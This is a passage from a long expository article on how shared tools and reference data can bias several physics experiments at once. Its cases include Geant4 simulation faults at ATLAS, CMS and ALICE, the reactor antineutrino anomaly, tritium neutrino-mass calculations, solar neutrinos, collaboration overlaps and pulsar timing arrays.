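| ATLAS endcap, pions | 10.6 and later | Average signal 2–3% too high, spread 15–20% too narrow |
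| CMS endcap prototype, pions | 11.2 | Average signal up to about 15% too high |

The CMS prototype is for a very finely segmented calorimeter that will replace the present endcap. Hugo and colleagues found the 15% excess for pions that began to shower in the prototype's hadronic section, and CMS and the Geant4 developers are still investigating it.

### One update, two experiments

The developers had been improving the high-energy string models, including Fritiof, since version 10.2. According to slides from the Geant4 Technical Forum (2019), they left the changes out of versions 10.3 and 10.4 to keep hadronic showers stable, then released them in 10.5. For version 10.6 they also lowered the upper end of the range where Bertini hands over to Fritiof from 12 GeV to 6 GeV. In *Hadronic Showers in Geant4 10.6*, Folger, Konstantinov and colleagues (2019) justified this on the grounds that Fritiof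 better described thin-target data at 8 and 12 GeV. These data come from beams hitting a target so thin that a particle rarely interacts twice.

The Geant4 10.6 update made some simulated showers less accurate for both large LHC experiments, ATLAS and CMS. In the ATLAS modules, the simulated spread became too narrow. *CMS Validation of Geant4 10.6* (Ivanchenko, 2019) compared a candidate for the new version with CMS test-beam data. Chi-squared per degree of freedom rose from 0.73 to 3.52 for positive pions. For positive kaons it improved from 26.8 to 13.3, which was still a very poor match.

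Oddly, better models of single collisions gave worse showers. This had happened before in version 10.2, when a change to Fritiof improved the agreement with thin-target data but raised the signal from showers in iron and copper by a few percent (Ribon, 2016). Earlier versions may have matched the calorimeters partly because several errors cancelled. If so, a good match for pions in one calorimeter would be weaker evidence about other particles and materials than it seems.

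Physicists can restore the match between simulation and data without finding the cause of the mismatch. They usually adjust the Birks coefficient, which sets how much signal a detector material loses when a particle deposits its energy very densely. Raising it reduced CMS's chi-squared for positive pions from 3.52 to 1.92. *Geant4 updates* (Ribon, 2023) reports that the developers have also found new settings for Fritiof that reproduce the spread in both ATLAS calorimeters. Both remedies fit the simulation to data from a few beams, so they are less reliable for untested particles.

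*Geant4 Validation on Test-Beam Calorimetry Data* (Pezzotti, Ribon and Konstantinov, 2023) reports that simulations of the LHC's 2015–2018 data used Geant4 versions 9.6 to 10.4, which predate the change. Keeping the physics models stable during a run makes results from different years comparable, but it also leaves any error in those models in every experiment's simulation for years.

Geant4 updates have also changed predictions of how many neutrons cosmic-ray muons knock out of the material around underground experiments. *Measurement and simulation of the muon-induced neutron yield in lead* (2013) found that the simulated yield rose with every new version up to 9.5. *Muon-induced background in a next-generation dark matter experiment based on liquid xenon* (2023) reported that it had fallen again by version 10.5. *Direct measurement of neutrons induced in lead by cosmic muons* (2018) counted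 significantly more neutrons than either of two Geant4 versions predicted, and the newer one, 10.3, was further off. Two dark matter searches that used the same version would both have underestimated this background.

### Antiprotons at ALICE

ALICE found a much larger error. *Midrapidity antiproton-to-proton ratio in pp collisions* (Aamodt, Abel and colleagues, 2010) reports how many antiprotons the LHC produces for each proton. Most detector effects cancel in this ratio, but absorption does not, because an antiproton that meets a nucleus can annihilate. ALICE therefore needed a simulation to estimate how many antiprotons it had lost.

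ALICE compared the cross sections in the available programs with published measurements. In GEANT3, the older program that ALICE used, the cross section for inelastic antiproton collisions was about twice the measured value at the relevant momenta. The version of Geant4 current at the time had the same fault. FLUKA, a separately developed program, described the data very well, so ALICE used it for the correction.

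The ALICE Collaboration (2013) reported the size of the effect in *Mid-rapidity anti-baryon to baryon ratios in pp collisions*. At the lowest momentum in the analysis, replacing GEANT3 with FLUKA changed the simulated antiproton detection efficiency by about 8%. The difference shrank at higher momentum, and for negative kaons it was about 2%. The total systematic uncertainty on the antiproton-to-proton ratio was 1.4%.

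With GEANT3 alone, ALICE would have corrected for too many lost antiprotons. Its antiproton-to-proton ratio at 7 TeV was 0.991, so the value at the lowest momentum would have been around 1.07. That would have looked suspicious, since collisions between two protons should not produce more antiprotons than protons. An equally large error in a quantity without such a limit would have been easier to miss.

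Switching toolkits helped only because FLUKA did not share the fault. Moving from GEANT3 to its successor, Geant4, would have left the error in place, and the two programs' results would have agreed. Published measurements showed that FLUKA was right. The Geant4 developers later added a new model for antiprotons and light antinuclei, available from a patch to version 9.4 onward (*Simulation of Light Antinucleus-Nucleus Interactions*, 2012). *Measurement of the low-energy antideuteron inelastic cross section* (2020) reports that ALICE measured antiproton absorption in its own detector material and found good agreement with Geant4 above 0.7 GeV/c.

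Replacing one program's collision models with another's does not always reveal an error in the simulation. D'Andrea and colleagues replaced Geant4's models of inelastic hadron collisions with FLUKA's in the simulation of the ATLAS endcap. FLUKA gave the correct depth for the centre of the shower and Geant4 did not, but the spread of the pion signals was 15–20% too narrow with both. Taking the difference between the two programs as the uncertainty on the spread would therefore have given a value near zero. The cause might be a similar error in both sets of collision models, or something in the rest of the simulation, which the swap left unchanged.

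### Has a Geant4 fault biased two collaborations' results?

There is no well-known case in which a fault in Geant4 biased published results from two collaborations, although a less prominent one may exist. This is moderately reassuring for jet energies at the LHC, because in-situ calibration would remove most of such an error. For quantities that the collaborations cannot calibrate with their own data, it is weak evidence that no such bias exists, because a shared fault would not make their results disagree.

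Known faults have sometimes lasted for years. The ATLAS endcap data that exposed the narrow pion spread date from 2000 and 2001. The spread changed in a 2018 release, but the developers first reported the change to ATLAS in 2021, after they had begun adding the ATLAS tests to their standard validation suite. ATLAS confirmed it in November 2022. *Concept of a fast neutron detector based on 10B-RPCs* (2021) describes a major fault in the directions of scattered neutrons that a user had reported more than five years before the developers fixed it. The developers told the researchers that nobody was in charge of that part of the code.

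Other users found faults in Geant4 because their own work relied on the affected code. Physicists on PandaX-II, a dark matter experiment in China, found that Geant4 assigned impossible gamma-ray energies to some nuclei, and corrected the code themselves (*An Improved Evaluation of the Neutron Background in the PandaX-II Experiment*, 2019). Researchers preparing the X-ray telescope NewAthena saw their simulated background rise significantly when they moved from version 10.6.3 to 11.2.2. They tested successive releases on a simplified model and recommended switching off a feature called the General Neutron Process. The developers have disabled it by default since version 11.4 (*High-statistics simulations of NewAthena WFI background using Geant4*, 2026).

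Some simulated interactions cannot be checked against data. When ALICE measured hyperons, heavier relatives of the proton, nobody had measured how often they collide inelastically with nuclei. The collaboration kept GEANT3's values and assumed they could be wrong by 100%, which added 0.5% to 1% to the uncertainty on its ratios. This contribution is small only because hyperons rarely interact before they decay. An untested cross section could matter far more for particles that cross more material.

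## Shared theoretical predictions and reference data

Many experiments can get a result only by comparing an event count with a prediction. If several use the same prediction, an error in it gives them all the same apparent surplus or deficit. The LEP experiments shared a theoretical rate for Bhabha scattering, and the neutrino experiments T2K and NOvA share assumptions about how neutrinos interact with nuclei. Neutrino physics is especially instructive because whole generations of its experiments relied on one calculation or one set of old measurements.

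### How physicists predict a reactor's antineutrinos

Nuclear reactors emit antineutrinos, the antimatter counterparts of neutrinos. When uranium and plutonium nuclei split, the fragments contain too many neutrons, so they decay by turning neutrons into protons. Each decay releases an electron and an antineutrino. A detector near the reactor registers the few antineutrinos that hit a proton and turn it into a neutron and a positron.

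Four nuclei cause nearly all the fissions: uranium-235, uranium-238, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241. The expected rate depends on the yield of the fuel,

$$\sigma_f = \sum_k f_k\,\sigma_k$$

where $f_k$ is the share of fissions in nucleus $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the detection cross section added up over all the antineutrinos that one such fission releases. For the French experiment Bugey-4, in units of 10<sup>−43</sup> cm², the sum is 0.538 × 6.61 + 0.078 × 10.10 + 0.328 × 4.34 + 0.056 × 5.97 = 6.10. Bugey-4 measured 5.75, which is 0.943 of the prediction.

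Three of the four values of $\sigma_k$ derive from measurements made in the 1980s at the Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble. Researchers there placed thin foils of uranium-235, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 in the institute's reactor and measured the energies of the emitted electrons. In a single kind of decay, the electron and antineutrino share a fixed amount of energy, so the antineutrino spectrum is nearly the mirror image of the electron spectrum. Because thousands of kinds of decay occur in a foil, the researchers fitted the total electron spectrum with about 30 hypothetical decays and converted each one into an antineutrino spectrum.

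Uranium-238 needs fast neutrons to split, but the Grenoble foils received slow ones. *Improved Predictions of Reactor Antineutrino Spectra* (2011) calculated uranium-238's antineutrino spectrum from nuclear databases because no measurement existed. That paper and a separate calculation by Huber also improved the conversion of the Grenoble electron data. Physicists call the combined prediction the Huber-Mueller model. It raised the expected antineutrino rate by about 3.5%, but both conversions relied on the Grenoble electron counts, so if those counts were too high, improving the conversion would not reveal the error.

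### The missing antineutrinos

*The Reactor Antineutrino Anomaly* (Mention, Fechner and colleagues, 2011) compared the higher prediction with 19 measurements made 9 to 95 metres from reactors in France, Switzerland, the Soviet Union and the United States. The mean ratio of measured to predicted rate fell from 0.976 ± 0.024 with the earlier prediction to 0.943 ± 0.023, which differs from 1 at a confidence level of 98.6%.

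The 19 ratios agreed well with each other, with a chi-squared of 19.6 for 18 degrees of freedom. Mention and colleagues assigned a 2% uncertainty common to all of them, mainly for the normalisation of the Grenoble spectra, and the question was whether 2% was enough. This common uncertainty makes up most of the ±0.023, so another 19 measurements of the same kind would hardly have reduced it.

One possible explanation was a new particle. Neutrinos change from one of their three known types into another as they travel. If there were a fourth, "sterile" type that detectors cannot register, some antineutrinos would disappear on the way. The fraction surviving at a distance $L$ would be

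$$P = 1 - \sin^2(2\theta)\,\sin^2\!\left(1.27\,\frac{\Delta m^2 L}{E}\right)$$

where $\theta$ sets how strongly the types mix, $\Delta m^2$ is the difference between their squared masses in eV², $L$ is in metres and the energy $E$ is in MeV. For a $\Delta m^2$ above about 1 eV², the second factor swings so quickly that a detector more than about 15 metres away sees only its average, one half. A $\sin^2(2\theta)$ of 0.115 then gives a deficit of 5.75% at every distance and energy. A prediction that is 6% too high gives the same pattern.

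Mention and colleagues listed a wrong prediction and a bias common to the experiments as alternative explanations for the deficit. They thought a common bias unlikely, since the detectors counted neutrons in two different ways and used several kinds of calibration source. They also argued that an error in the prediction for a single nucleus could not explain the deficit, because reactors burning almost pure uranium-235 showed about the same deficit as those burning a mixture. That argument was weaker than it looked, because uranium-235 supplies about 58% of the yield at Bugey-4, so a 5% error in its spectrum alone would produce a deficit of about 5% at the pure reactors and 3% at the mixed ones. That difference was too small to detect reliably, since even the most precise of the pure-uranium measurements had uncertainties of nearly 4%.

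The experiments also relied on shared reference data, such as the neutron's average lifetime. Physicists use it to calculate the detection cross section, because the same force governs neutron decay and antineutrino detection. An antineutrino experiment at the Grenoble reactor in 1980 used 926 seconds. By 1995 the accepted lifetime was 889 seconds, which raised the predicted rate by 4%. Part of the team revised the result that year and corrected a 9.5% error in the reactor's reported power. The ratio of measured to predicted rates dropped from 0.955 to 0.832. Unlike the power error, which affected only that experiment, an error in the lifetime affects every experiment that uses the same value.

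CHOOZ, a French experiment about a kilometre from its reactors, avoided the Grenoble normalisation by using the yield measured at Bugey-4, with small corrections for the different fuel. This reduced the uncertainty on its expected rate from 2.7% to 1.6%, but it also made CHOOZ's result depend on Bugey-4's. If antineutrinos had disappeared within the first 15 metres, the loss would already have been included in CHOOZ's expected rate, and CHOOZ would have seen no deficit.

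### Going back to the electrons

In Moscow, researchers at the Kurchatov Institute repeated part of the Grenoble work in a way that avoided its hardest step. To get the number of electrons per fission, the Grenoble group had to know how many neutrons hit each foil, and it determined this separately for uranium and plutonium. The Moscow researchers exposed foils of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 at the same time and measured only the ratio of their electron spectra:

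$$R = \frac{S_{235}}{S_{239}} = \frac{n_{235}}{n_{239}}\cdot\frac{N_{239}}{N_{235}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{239}}{\sigma_{235}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of electrons detected, $N$ the number of nuclei in the foil and $\sigma$ the fission cross section. The number of neutrons cancels, and the remaining systematic uncertainty is 0.5%.

Kopeikin, Skorokhvatov and Titov (2021), in *Reevaluating reactor antineutrino spectra with new measurements*, reported that the Grenoble ratio was too high by a factor of 1.054 ± 0.002. The factor was nearly constant from 2.5 to 7.5 MeV. That points to an error in the normalisation, because an error in measuring electron energies would have changed the shape.

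The Grenoble group had quoted normalisation uncertainties of 1.8% for uranium-235 and 2.3% for plutonium-239. These combine to about 2.9% on the ratio, so an error of 5.4% would be unlikely but plausible. If the whole error is in the uranium spectrum, it is three times that spectrum's quoted uncertainty.

Because a ratio cannot show which of its two parts is wrong, Kopeikin and colleagues used antineutrino data to attribute the error to uranium. Plutonium builds up in reactor fuel as uranium burns, so researchers at the Daya Bay experiment in China could work out a separate antineutrino yield for each from changes in the detection rate. The uranium-235 yield was below the Huber-Mueller prediction, while the plutonium-239 yield agreed with it. STEREO, which measured antineutrinos from nearly pure uranium-235 fuel at the Grenoble reactor itself, also found fewer than predicted.

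With the uranium spectra scaled down by a factor of 1.054, the ratio of measured to predicted yield became 1.007 ± 0.031 at Daya Bay and 1.012 ± 0.043 at STEREO. These figures are not fully independent, because the same two experiments had helped to decide which spectrum to correct. The factor itself was derived without data from antineutrino detectors. The correction also gives a uranium-to-plutonium yield ratio of 1.45 ± 0.03. According to Hayes (2024), in *Applications of Fission*, any reasonable conversion of the Grenoble spectra has to give about 1.53, while Daya Bay measured 1.445 ± 0.097 and a calculation from nuclear databases gives 1.445.

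If both the 2011 conversion and the Moscow ratio are right, two errors partly cancelled before 2011, with the old conversion giving too few antineutrinos and the uranium normalisation too many. Correcting only the conversion would then have created most of the anomaly.

### How uranium-238 inherited the normalisation

*Experimental Determination of the Antineutrino Spectrum of the Fission Products of 238U* (Haag, Gütlein and colleagues, 2013) reports a measurement of uranium-238 made with fast neutrons at a reactor in Garching, near Munich. The team also measured uranium-235 with the same apparatus, scaled the uranium-235 spectrum to match the one from Grenoble, and applied the same scale to uranium-238. This strongly reduced their systematic errors, but it carried any error in the Grenoble normalisation into their result.

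The Garching yield for uranium-238 agreed with the database calculations, which looked like confirmation from a separate source. Dividing by 1.054 lowers the measured yield by about 5%, roughly the uncertainty of the measurement, so the earlier agreement was a weak test. Kopeikin and colleagues adopted the Garching spectrum and scaled it down by the same factor as uranium-235, so the two uranium spectra in their prediction depend on the same correction.

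### Why the Grenoble normalisation might be wrong

The Grenoble group counted neutrons by replacing the foil with a calibration target, such as lead-207. A lead nucleus that captures a neutron usually releases a gamma ray, but in about one case in ten thousand it ejects an electron instead. The group can calculate the number of neutrons from the number of these electrons if it knows the capture cross section and the fraction of captures that eject an electron. If the assumed cross section is too large, the group infers too few neutrons, and therefore too few fissions and too many electrons per fission.

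In *Can decay heat measurements tell us something about the Reactor Antineutrino Anomaly?*, Sonzogni, Lorek and colleagues (2023) traced Grenoble's lead cross section of 712 millibarns to a 1981 compilation, which had taken it from a 1963 conference paper. The 2018 edition of the compilation gives 647 millibarns, 9% lower. Grenoble used lead for uranium-235 and plutonium-241, but indium and gold for plutonium-239. This could explain why its result is wrong for uranium-235 but right for plutonium-239.

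Onillon and Letourneau, in *Applied Antineutrino Physics 2018 Proceedings* (2019), had also lowered the lead cross section, but they found no error in the calibration because they used a newer value for the fraction of ejected electrons that was 10.5% higher. The two changes cancel, and the new calibration divided by the old one was 0.999 ± 0.026. Sonzogni and colleagues object that the current tables behind the newer fraction stop at 6 MeV, while the lead gamma ray has an energy of 7.37 MeV. Their own extrapolation agrees with the value Grenoble used. The lead explanation therefore depends largely on a number that both groups had to take from theory. Onillon and Letourneau's preliminary check of the indium calibration of uranium-235, which does not involve lead, gave 0.998 ± 0.028, which is mild evidence against a 5% error.

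Sonzogni and colleagues also used electron spectra that Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured in the 1970s for research on reactor accidents. For the ratio of uranium-235 to plutonium-239, these data agree better with the lower trend found in Moscow, although at 3.5 to 4.5 MeV they lie about halfway between Moscow and Grenoble. The data also suggest that Grenoble's plutonium-241 spectrum is too low. A lead cross section that was too large would have made it too high, so the lead error cannot explain all the discrepancies. Sonzogni and colleagues call it paradoxical that one group got both plutonium spectra right but the uranium spectrum wrong, when the uranium measurement was more precise. They want all the electron spectra remeasured.

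### The anomaly in 2025 and 2026

*Revival of the Reactor Antineutrino Anomaly* (Giunti, Li and Zhang, 2026) compares 28 measurements with four predictions. Two are summation calculations, which add up the decays listed in nuclear databases and do not use the Grenoble electron measurements. The third column applies each prediction to the average fuel at Daya Bay, where the latest measured yield is 5.84 ± 0.07.

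| Prediction | Origin of the uranium-235 spectrum | Predicted yield at Daya Bay | Mean measured/predicted, all experiments | Size of the deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber-Mueller, 2011 | Grenoble electrons | 6.26 | 0.934 | 2.6σ |
| Summation, 2019 | Nuclear databases | 6.01 | 0.960 | 1.2σ |
| Kurchatov, 2021 | Grenoble electrons, rescaled | 6.02 | 0.983 | 0.6σ |
| Summation, 2023 | Nuclear databases | 6.02 | 0.955 | 2.2σ |

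All three newer predictions of the uranium-235 yield are 5% to 7% below the Huber-Mueller value. The summation calculations are good evidence that the older value was too high, because they do not use the same source data.

The ratio of measured to predicted antineutrino yield at Daya Bay is now about 0.97 with the Kurchatov prediction, down from the 1.007 that Kopeikin and colleagues reported. The ratio fell because Daya Bay's measured yield has dropped from 5.94 to 5.84 and because Giunti and colleagues use slightly higher predicted yields.

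The three newer predictions for Daya Bay's fuel are almost identical, yet the significance of the deficit ranges from 0.6 to 2.2 standard deviations. The difference comes mostly from the predictions' uncertainties, especially how strongly the errors for the four nuclei are correlated. In the 2023 calculation, each nucleus has an uncertainty of about 3.3%. For Daya Bay's fuel, the prediction is therefore uncertain by 2.1% if the four errors are uncorrelated and by 3.3% if they are fully correlated, which makes the same deficit less significant. When Giunti and colleagues kept the 2023 yields but substituted the strong correlations of the Kurchatov prediction, the significance fell from 2.2 to 0.8 standard deviations.

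The 2023 calculation has correlations of about 0.001 between the nuclei. That is surprisingly small, because many of the same fragments appear in the fission of all four, so an error in the data for one fragment should affect several spectra. If the true correlations are larger, the revived anomaly is weaker than 2.2 standard deviations.

The shape of the spectrum is a separate problem. Daya Bay, RENO, Double Chooz and NEOS all found more events than predicted at detected energies of about 4 to 6 MeV. Sonzogni and colleagues found that this bump remained after the Kurchatov correction, which multiplies a spectrum by a constant and so cannot remove a bump. About a quarter of the decays belong to a "forbidden" class with spectra that are harder to calculate, according to *Study of β Decay Shape Factors in First-Forbidden Transitions* (2026), which describes the bump as still unexplained. Daya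 Bay's 2025 analysis of 4.7 million antineutrino candidates found a total rate compatible with some of the newer predictions but large differences in shape, according to Barčot, Serao and Capolupo's *Neutrino Anomalies and Tensions* (2026).

A better prediction can remove the reason for proposing a sterile neutrino without showing that none exists. To test for one, experiments compare antineutrino spectra at different distances from the same reactor, a method that depends little on the predicted spectrum. STEREO and the American experiment PROSPECT compared separate segments of their detectors, while the Russian experiment DANSS moves its whole detector up and down below the core. STEREO and PROSPECT found no sign of oscillation into a sterile neutrino, and Barčot and colleagues conclude that reactor data now exclude large regions of the possible masses and mixings. Some regions remain open,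 especially where the oscillation is too fast for detectors to resolve.

Another shared input, the calculated probability that gallium captures a neutrino, once strengthened the case for sterile neutrinos. In tests with strong radioactive sources, the gallium solar neutrino detectors GALLEX and SAGE counted fewer neutrinos than expected. Mention and colleagues combined these deficits with the reactor data and results from an accelerator experiment, and disfavoured the absence of oscillation at 99.8% confidence. BEST, a newer gallium experiment, has since found 0.79 ± 0.05 and 0.77 ± 0.05 of the expected rate in two zones at different distances from its source. The expected rates in all three gallium experiments depend on the calculated capture probability. Theorists usually infer most of this probability from the half-life of germanium-71, the nucleus that the capture produces. Barčot and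 colleagues describe a calculation from September 2026 that keeps this half-life but lowers the capture probability enough to fit the counts. The calculation still needs independent checks. Detecting the neutrinos by their collisions with electrons would test the sources without using the gallium calculation.

### An impossible neutrino mass

In the reactor case, physicists could doubt for years that the prediction was wrong. But two experiments on tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, produced an impossible result.

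Tritium decays into helium-3, an electron and an antineutrino, and releases about 18,600 eV. If the neutrino has mass, it always takes at least the corresponding energy, which slightly changes the electron spectrum near its upper end. Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance of an electron's energy below the maximum, and $m$ the neutrino mass in energy units. The rate is then proportional to

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-m^2}\;\approx\;\varepsilon^2-\frac{m^2}{2}$$

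Physicists fit the squared neutrino mass, $m^2$, to the beta-decay data. A positive value means that there are fewer electrons near the end of the energy spectrum than a massless neutrino would produce. An excess of electrons there gives a negative value, which is impossible for the square of a real mass.

Experiments at Los Alamos and Livermore both used tritium gas, in which the atoms come in pairs. After one atom decays, the remaining molecule often keeps some of the energy, and theorists have to calculate how much and how often. Both groups used the same calculation, published by Fackler and others in 1985. Both found an excess of electrons, of about 2 standard deviations at Los Alamos and about 6 at Livermore, where the uncertainties were much smaller.

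Bodine, Parno and Robertson (2015), in *Assessment of molecular effects on neutrino mass measurements from tritium beta decay*, estimated what the experiments would have found with a later calculation by Saenz and others:

| Squared neutrino mass (eV²) | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| As published, with the 1985 calculation | −147 ± 79 | −130 ± 25 |
| With the modern calculation | 20 ± 79 | 37 ± 25 |

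The size of the change follows from the formula for the rate. The energy left in the molecule varies from decay to decay, and averaging over it replaces $\varepsilon^2$ with $\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_b^2$, where $\varepsilon$ now means the distance below the average maximum and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the energy left behind. The rate is then proportional to

$$\varepsilon^2+\sigma_b^2-\frac{m^2}{2}$$

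If a calculation underestimates the variance, the fitted $m^2$ is too low by twice the error. The 1985 calculation gave a variance of 611.0 eV², and the modern one gives 694.5 eV². Twice the difference is 167 eV², which equals the shift in both columns.

The correction shifted both results equally, so they differed by 17 eV² before and after. The error was detectable only because it had pushed both values of $m^2$ below zero, which is physically impossible. If the true $m^2$ had been around 400 eV², both experiments would have reported about 250 eV², and nobody would have had reason to suspect an error.

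Three other experiments of the period, in Beijing, Tokyo and Zurich, used more complicated tritium compounds. Their values were also negative, though compatible with zero.

The correction is an estimate, because the original data of both American experiments are lost. The modern calculation was not adjusted to give a sensible neutrino mass, which makes its success more convincing. Bodine and colleagues also compared the experiments' values for the energy released in the decay with a measurement that does not involve beta decay, based on the masses of tritium and helium-3 ions as determined from their motion in a magnetic field. That measurement gave 18,589.8 ± 1.2 eV. The new calculation moves the Los Alamos value from 18,588.6 to 18,589.3 eV, and the Livermore value from 18,586.6 to 18,587.3 eV. Both values move closer to the measurement, but only by 0.7 eV, and their uncertainties are 2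 eV or more. This check supports the experiments' energy scales more than it distinguishes between the two calculations.

### Two experiments that agreed against the theory

The modern calculation still disagreed with two experiments from the 1950s that used mass spectrometers to measure how often the molecule stays intact after a decay. For molecules of one tritium and one ordinary hydrogen atom, the experiments found 93.2 ± 1.9% and 89.5 ± 1.1%, while the calculation gave 55% to 57%. Because the two measurements agreed with each other, the discrepancy looked like a serious problem for every neutrino mass experiment that relied on the calculation.

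Lin, Burritt and colleagues (2020) settled the question in *Beta decay of molecular tritium*, using a different kind of instrument. An electric field pulled the ions towards a detector at one end of the chamber and the electrons towards a detector at the other, while a magnetic field kept both from drifting into the walls. Each ion's flight time and energy gave its mass. The team moved the ion detector sideways to count ions that landed off-centre, and found that 56.5 ± 0.6% of the molecules had stayed together.

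Nobody knows for certain why the earlier experiments were wrong. One of the original researchers suspected that his spectrometer was worse at detecting fragments that flew off sideways with more energy. Broken molecules produce such fragments, so both instruments would have missed many of them and overestimated the share of molecules that stayed intact. If so, the shared error came from a weakness of the method, and the theory was right.

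KATRIN, the large tritium experiment in Germany, uses the same modern calculation. Project 8, a planned successor in the United States, would also use it if it used molecular tritium. For KATRIN, a 1% error in the calculated spread of the molecule's lowest energy states would contribute 0.006 eV² to a total systematic budget of 0.017 eV².

### The solar model that was right

For about three decades, starting in the late 1960s, every experiment that looked for neutrinos from the Sun found only about a third to 60% of the expected number. They all compared their counts with the same standard model of the Sun's interior, which predicts how fast nuclear reactions happen there. Many physicists reasonably suspected the model, because a small error in the temperature of the Sun's core greatly changes the predicted number of high-energy neutrinos.

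The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada resolved the solar neutrino problem by measuring the neutrinos in two ways. In one reaction, a neutrino turns into an electron inside the detector. At solar energies, only electron neutrinos, the type the Sun produces, can do this. Barčot and colleagues explain that such "charged-current" reactions identify a neutrino's type by the particle it turns into, while "neutral-current" reactions do not distinguish between types. The observatory used a neutral-current reaction to count all three types together. The total agreed with the solar model, but only about a third of the neutrinos were electron neutrinos, because the rest had changed type on the way.

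This comparison does not need the solar model, because both counts refer to the same neutrinos. If both counts had been low by the same proportion, the model would have been wrong. The earlier experiments could not distinguish a Sun producing fewer neutrinos from neutrinos changing type, because they were sensitive only or mostly to electron neutrinos, and either would reduce that count.

KamLAND, a Japanese detector, then found the same effect with antineutrinos from reactors an average of 180 kilometres away. Its expected rate depended on reactor predictions that were later questioned, but Mention and colleagues found that raising those predictions by 3.5% had no significant effect on KamLAND's solar results. KamLAND's oscillation signal was much larger than an error of a few percent in the reactor prediction could produce, while the deficit near the reactors was about the same size as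 the possible error in the prediction.

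## Overlapping people, data and expectations

Physicists choose which programs and reference values their experiments use, often after talking to colleagues elsewhere or reading rivals' papers. They link collaborations in four main ways. Some physicists and institutions belong to more than one collaboration. Physicists who change collaborations bring their methods with them. Members of rival collaborations sit on joint working groups that recommend common predictions and procedures. And almost everyone who measures a quantity knows what earlier experiments found, which can affect when they stop looking for mistakes.

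### Members and moves

Overlap in people is easiest to count from author lists. *Joint neutrino oscillation analysis from the T2K and NOvA experiments* (Abubakar, Acero et al., 2025) lists the members of the two neutrino collaborations separately, more than 500 people in total. Seven of about 120 institutions have authors in both lists: the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow, Michigan State University, the University of Houston, Pittsburgh, Minnesota and the University of California at Irvine. The last three have a separate entry for each collaboration.

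Individual people overlap much less. V. Matveev of the Moscow institute is in both author lists, but about twenty of his colleagues there signed only for T2K. A shared institution is therefore weak evidence of a shared error. Colleagues may pick up the same habits, but these matter only if they affect both analyses. T2K and NOvA simulate neutrino interactions with different software packages and physics models, though they often tune the models to the same external data. Tests found no significant effect from the remaining correlations.

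There is no well-known count of physicists who have belonged to both ATLAS and CMS. Moves between the two are surely common, since young physicists work on short contracts and both experiments need the same skills. The effect of these moves is hard to isolate, because good methods also spread through publications, as Grannis and Montgomery pointed out.

People who move between projects can also help to find errors. The two corrections to LEP's luminosity came partly from people who had worked on a future collider or on BHLUMI. Someone who knows a shared tool well is more likely to notice what is wrong with it and to know which experiments used it.

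### Joint working groups

ATLAS and CMS set up a joint working group on the top quark in 2011. Analysts from both collaborations take part, and the group produces combinations and recommendations (*Review of recent top-quark LHC combinations*, 2014). CERN says the group's remit includes defining the event generators and theoretical calculations that the measurements need. Its subgroups meet in closed sessions for members of the experiments. In *News Experience from the LHCTopWG*, Seidel (2018) names three members from ATLAS, three from CMS, one from LHCb and one from CERN's LHC physics centre, besides those who work on particular combinations, so a small group can influence the analyses of several thousand people.

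Higgs boson research has similar groups. *WG1 "close up"* (Mellado, Grazzini and colleagues, 2016) describes one with a mandate to recommend cross sections and decay rates. Another, the LHC Higgs Combination Group, formed in December 2010 to settle how ATLAS and CMS would jointly exclude a Higgs boson or characterise an excess of events. The two collaborations had therefore already worked out common statistical procedures when they hid their results from each other in 2012. Hiding the results could not protect them from an error in a predicted Higgs cross section that both had adopted.

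There is still a good argument for common recipes. If ATLAS and CMS use the same prediction and list its uncertainty under the same name, physicists can treat the error as shared when they combine the results. If each collaboration chose its own prediction, the errors would overlap only partly, and by an unknown amount. Joint meetings also let analysts find out where they treat the same uncertainty differently. However, separate choices might have given different answers and so exposed a mistake. Each collaboration could keep some of that benefit by also publishing its result with a prediction it chose itself.

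### Three groups watching the same pulsars

Pulsars are spinning remnants of stars whose radio beams sweep past the Earth. Some pulsars spin hundreds of times a second, and their pulses arrive very regularly. A passing gravitational wave makes the pulses arrive slightly early or late. Several groups time dozens of pulsars for years to look for a background of very low-frequency gravitational waves, probably from pairs of giant black holes.

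The signature is a pattern across pairs of pulsars. For two pulsars separated by an angle $\theta$ on the sky, the expected correlation between their timing shifts is

$$\Gamma(\theta)=\frac12-\frac{x}{4}+\frac32\,x\ln x,\qquad x=\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2}$$

A background of gravitational waves should correlate the pulse arrival times of different pulsars in a pattern called the Hellings–Downs curve. The correlation is 0.5 for neighbouring pulsars, about −0.15 for pulsars 90 degrees apart and 0.25 for pulsars on opposite sides of the sky. In 2020 and 2021 the North American group NANOGrav, the European EPTA and the Australian PPTA all reported a similar slow wander in the arrival times of many pulsars, but no evidence for or against the pattern. Their agreement was not enough to show that gravitational waves were the cause, because pulsars also wander on their own.

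In June 2023 all three collaborations reported evidence for the pattern, and the EPTA's analysis also used data from the Indian group InPTA. The third column of the table sums the overlaps reported in *Comparing recent PTA results on the nanohertz stochastic gravitational wave background* (International Pulsar Timing Array Collaboration, 2023).

| Group | Pulsars observed | Also in another group's data | Chance of a false alarm | Strength of the background (10<sup>−15</sup>) |
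|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPTA and InPTA | 25 | 22 | about 0.001 | 2.5 ± 0.7 |
| NANOGrav | 68 | 26 | 0.001 or 0.00005, depending on method | 2.4 (+0.7, −0.6) |
| PPTA | 32 | 17 | 0.02 | 2.0 (+0.3, −0.2) |

The ranges in the last column cover 90% probability for the first two groups and 68% for the third. Every pair of groups agreed within one standard deviation. But 27 pulsars appear in more than one data set, and 11 appear in all three. If a pulsar's rotation wanders, every telescope that times it records the same wander. If the wanders of several pulsars happen to resemble the Hellings–Downs pattern, all the groups that watch those pulsars see the same false signal, even if they use separate telescopes.

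The three groups also used the same two programs, enterprise to compare models with data and PTMCMCSampler to explore the possible parameter values. The joint comparison used both programs again, so it could not have revealed a fault in either. The consortium also multiplied the three groups' probability distributions together to get a more precise estimate, and acknowledged that this was not strictly fair because the results were not independent.

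Pulsar timing groups also correct for the Earth's motion using tables of the planets' positions, which they get from a small number of sources. An error in these tables would shift pulses from opposite directions in opposite ways, and a faulty time standard would shift all pulses equally. Neither pattern matches the Hellings–Downs curve, so comparing the signal with that curve gives some protection against these errors that agreement between groups does not.

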